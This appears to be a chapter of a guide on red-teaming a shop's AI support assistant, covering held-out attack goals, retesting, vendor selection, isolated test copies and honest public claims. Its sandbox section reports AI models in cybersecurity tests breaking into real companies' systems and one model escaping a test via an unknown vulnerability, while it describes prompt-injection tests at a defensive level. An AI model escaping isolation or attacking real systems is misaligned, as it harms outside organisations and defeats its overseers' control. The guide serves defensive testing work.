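The test becomes less informative once the developers start working to pass it. A developer might instruct the model never to reveal a relative's address. The test would then pass, but a customer who mentioned a neighbour's order might still get the neighbour's address. A better repair would restrict the order lookup to the logged-in customer's own orders, which would stop both attacks. The test would pass after either repair, so the result doesn't show which one the developer made.

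Published results show the same pattern on a larger scale. GPT-5.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both resisted existing attacks better than newly written ones. Old tests are still worth running because a new model or a careless edit can bring back an old fault. But a growing number of passed tests mostly shows that the shop has fixed the faults it already knew about.

Held-out attacks help reveal this problem. Someone who doesn't develop the assistant keeps the 200 held-out goals and runs them only before a release. The shop should keep goals that use the same trick in the same set, so that the "sister" attack doesn't end up in one set and the "neighbour" attack in the other. If 1% of the visible goals succeed but 8% of the held-out ones do, the developers have probably tuned the assistant to the tests they could see.

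Once a developer has read the conversation in which a held-out goal succeeded, that goal is no longer an independent test, so the shop moves it to the permanent tests and writes a replacement. Developers who often see only the total scores can also end up tuning to the held-out set, for example by trying ten versions of the instructions and keeping the one with the best held-out score. New human attacks are the best protection against this, which is one reason to repeat the human exercise after large changes.

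### Live traffic and retesting

In live service, ordinary code checks every refund against the order's price before it is issued. A safety evaluator checks the replies for leaks and false promises, blocks the clearest cases and sends doubtful ones to staff. Every week, staff also read 50 random conversations that the evaluator didn't flag, to look for problems it missed. Four weeks without a problem could still mean a failure rate of about 1.5%, so this sample is better for finding common mistakes than rare attacks.

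The manager responsible for refunds also needs a rule for switching off the refund tool. The shop has decided to tolerate 200 euros a month in improper refunds, so it could switch the tool off automatically at that amount and let employees handle refunds until someone finds the cause. Every confirmed failure in live service becomes a permanent test, as a tester's finding does.

Some changes require more than the small set of tests. In the Promptfoo guide *OWASP Red Teaming*, Sauter recommends considering a new run when developers deploy a new model or add a retrieval source. The table applies this to the shop.

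| Event | What the shop repeats or adds |
|---|---|
| New model | The full automated run, a new check of the grader, and at least one day of human attacks |
| New tool, or wider rights for an old one | The design review, direct tool calls, new attack goals and a human exercise on that tool |
| New data source | Planted instructions that enter by the same route as real documents, and searches from accounts with different rights |
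| New grader | Grading of saved responses with both graders, before comparing new rates with old ones |
| New OWASP edition | A comparison of the old and new category texts, new labels, and tests for anything added |
| New attack technique, or a failure in live service | Attacks based on it, against every place where it could work |
| Three months without any of these | The full automated run, in case a supplier has changed something without notice |

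A new model is a reason to recheck the grader, which may detect one model's refusals more easily than another's. When the shop adds a data source, it should test the search as well as the replies. OWASP treats a search that returns another customer's document as a failure even if the model then does not use it.

New guidance, such as a new OWASP edition, requires less work than a new tool because it doesn't make the assistant any less safe. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, has eight phases from planning to remediation, whereas the project's 2025 guide had four. The shop can check the new manual for anything it has missed without reorganising its tests around eight headings.

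### Questions for an outside supplier

The shop may want to buy some of this work. OWASP (2026) published its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* on 4 February, for buyers of both human services and automated tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the criteria in detail. A buyer should ask whether the supplier can:

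- hold conversations of several turns and test what an application remembers between sessions
- test tool calls, including whether an ordinary user can get an agent to use an administrator's tool
- explain how it calculates severity, and reproduce its results
- have people verify serious findings
- keep logs that allow an exact replay of an attack with several steps
- run destructive tool calls in a safe environment
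- say how long it keeps the customer's data and whether outside model providers receive it

Warning signs in a testing supplier include stock jailbreak prompts presented as its own work, vague promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check only what the model writes. A preset that promises results for all ten OWASP risks comes close to promising complete coverage. To find out whether a supplier checks more than the model's text, the buyer could ask it to test a copy of the assistant that pays the kettle refund twice without mentioning it. If the supplier's report misses the duplicate payment, the supplier isn't checking the ledger.

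The criteria divide applications into simple ones, such as customer chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review by a German security firm, objects that even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The shop's assistant looks like a chatbot but can pay out money, so the shop should use the questions for advanced systems. The firm also thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites and services around the model. It sells penetration tests by human experts, so it has an interest in the objection about automated tools, though the comparisons of people and tools also favour using both.

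A supplier's tools also limit what it can find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team hired to test a bank. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building's security, but they could make employees suspicious and harder to deceive. The shop should therefore decide which failures matter most before it looks at suppliers' products.

Some of the firms a buyer might assess with the criteria also fund OWASP's project or write for it. Sponsors pay between $7,500 and $35,000 a year, according to OWASP, and their logos appear in each document the project produces. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* states that sponsorship doesn't affect the project's governance. In March, OWASP (2026) named eight new sponsors. One of them, Fujitsu, contributes to OWASP's guidelines and uses OWASP's mappings to develop its own vulnerability scanner. None of this shows that a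 sponsor shaped the criteria to suit itself, and the criteria include warning signs that would count against many suppliers. But a supplier's sponsorship is not evidence of the quality of its tests.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

An attack on the live assistant could trigger a real payment, expose a real customer's address or plant an instruction in a document that the assistant reads again later, so the shop should attack a copy instead. A copy protects outsiders only if it is properly isolated, and in 2026 two leading developers disclosed tests in which the isolation failed.

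Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems or run code on them. According to Republic World's *Anthropic’s Claude Thought the Internet Was a Simulation*, the models had been working in environments run with an outside partner, Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the environments were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one in the exercise, and reached a database of production data. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular hadn't configured the isolation controls for the tests and corrected this the same day.

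OpenAI disclosed a similar case with Irregular, as well as a different kind of failure in which its models escaped from an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, rightly warns against treating these as the same failure. Better configuration would have prevented the first kind, but the second happened in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

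The shop's assistant can send emails and call outside services, so the precautions for a system that searches for ways to break into other companies also apply to it, on a smaller scale.

The network should isolate the test copy by blocking every outside connection except those the test needs. Telling the model that it is offline isn't enough. If the shop rents its model over the internet, the copy can't be fully offline, so the shop allows connections to the model's address and the suite's own service. Before each run, a script tries to reach another outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails.

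The shop lists the exact systems that the suite and the assistant may contact. Invented customers and companies should use domain names ending in ".test", which is reserved for testing, so that no fictional target can turn out to be a real business.

The test copy of the system uses invented customers, a payment account with no money and a mailbox that holds every outgoing email instead of sending it. It has its own passwords, so an agent that finds one can't use it on the live system. The test accounts should still have realistic roles.

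A program stops the run at the first attempt to contact anything outside the allowed list, and a named employee can stop it at any time. The shop can't leave this decision to the model. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* reports that one of Anthropic's models halted after recognising that it had reached an unrelated production system, while the earlier ones carried on. After a stop, the shop keeps the logs, finds out what the agent reached, and informs anyone affected. It should rehearse this procedure once before the first large run.

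If a supplier runs the tests, the contract has to cover the supplier's equipment too. SC Media recommends a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, its network rules, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. The supplier should also have to tell the shop about any serious fault in an environment its tests used, even if another customer's test revealed it, so that the shop can ask which of its past runs were affected. The shop can't assume that an outside victim would have reported an intrusion, because two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed theirs.

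A few checks on the live system are still useful, for example to confirm that its filters match those in the copy. An employee can run these checks by sending harmless messages from a marked test account while someone is watching the ledger.

### What the shop can claim afterwards

Suppose the held-out run ends with two successes among the 200 goals, each in one of its five conversations. In both cases, a planted delivery note changed the wording of a reply but caused no payment or leak. The shop's marketing department drafts this statement:

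> Our support assistant is OWASP-certified and fully compliant with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Independent experts tested it against all ten OWASP risks. It resisted 99.8% of attacks, which proves that it is secure against prompt injection. We monitor it continuously.

The evidence supports a longer and less impressive one:

> In November 2026, we tested version 14 of our support assistant in an isolated copy, with its refund tool and filters switched on. Using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, we tested for prompt injection, disclosure of customer data, excessive agency and misinformation, and reviewed the other six risks by inspection. We could not inspect the rented model's training data. Two outside testers attacked the assistant for two days each, and our staff ran the automated tests. After repairs, we tried 200 attack goals that the developers had not seen, with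 five conversations for each. Two of 50 planted instructions changed the wording of a reply. We found no excess refunds or disclosure of another customer's data. These results are part of our evidence for Measure 2.7 of NIST's AI RMF 1.0. Neither OWASP nor NIST has reviewed the assistant. Software checks every refund before payment, and staff read 50 unflagged conversations a week.

| Claim in the first version | Why the evidence doesn't support it | What the second version does instead |
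|---|---|---|
| "OWASP-certified" | The shop used OWASP's categories, but OWASP didn't examine the assistant | Names the list and edition, and says that OWASP hasn't reviewed the assistant |
| "Fully compliant" with NIST's framework | The framework is voluntary, and 50 of its 72 items lie outside the Measure function | Offers the results as part of the evidence for one item |
| "Independent experts tested it against all ten OWASP risks" | Outsiders did four days of attacks, staff did the rest, and nobody could inspect the model's training data | Says who did what, and names the gap |
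| "Passed 99.8% of attacks" | This counts 998 of 1,000 conversations, but 4% of the planted instructions worked at least once | Gives the number of goals, the attempts per goal and the successes |
| "Proves that it is secure against prompt injection" | Two injections worked, and even a clean run couldn't rule out others | Describes the effect of those two and what the shop looked for without finding |
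| "We monitor it continuously" | Readers can't tell what the shop checks or who acts on the results | Names two checks and how often they happen |

The word "certified" may become harder to interpret because the home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange* now advertises an "AI security certification". Using the Top 10 to organise tests doesn't earn the assistant a certificate.

The second statement also applies only to version 14. If the shop gives version 15 a tool for issuing store credit, it shouldn't use the statement to describe that version until it has tested the tool.
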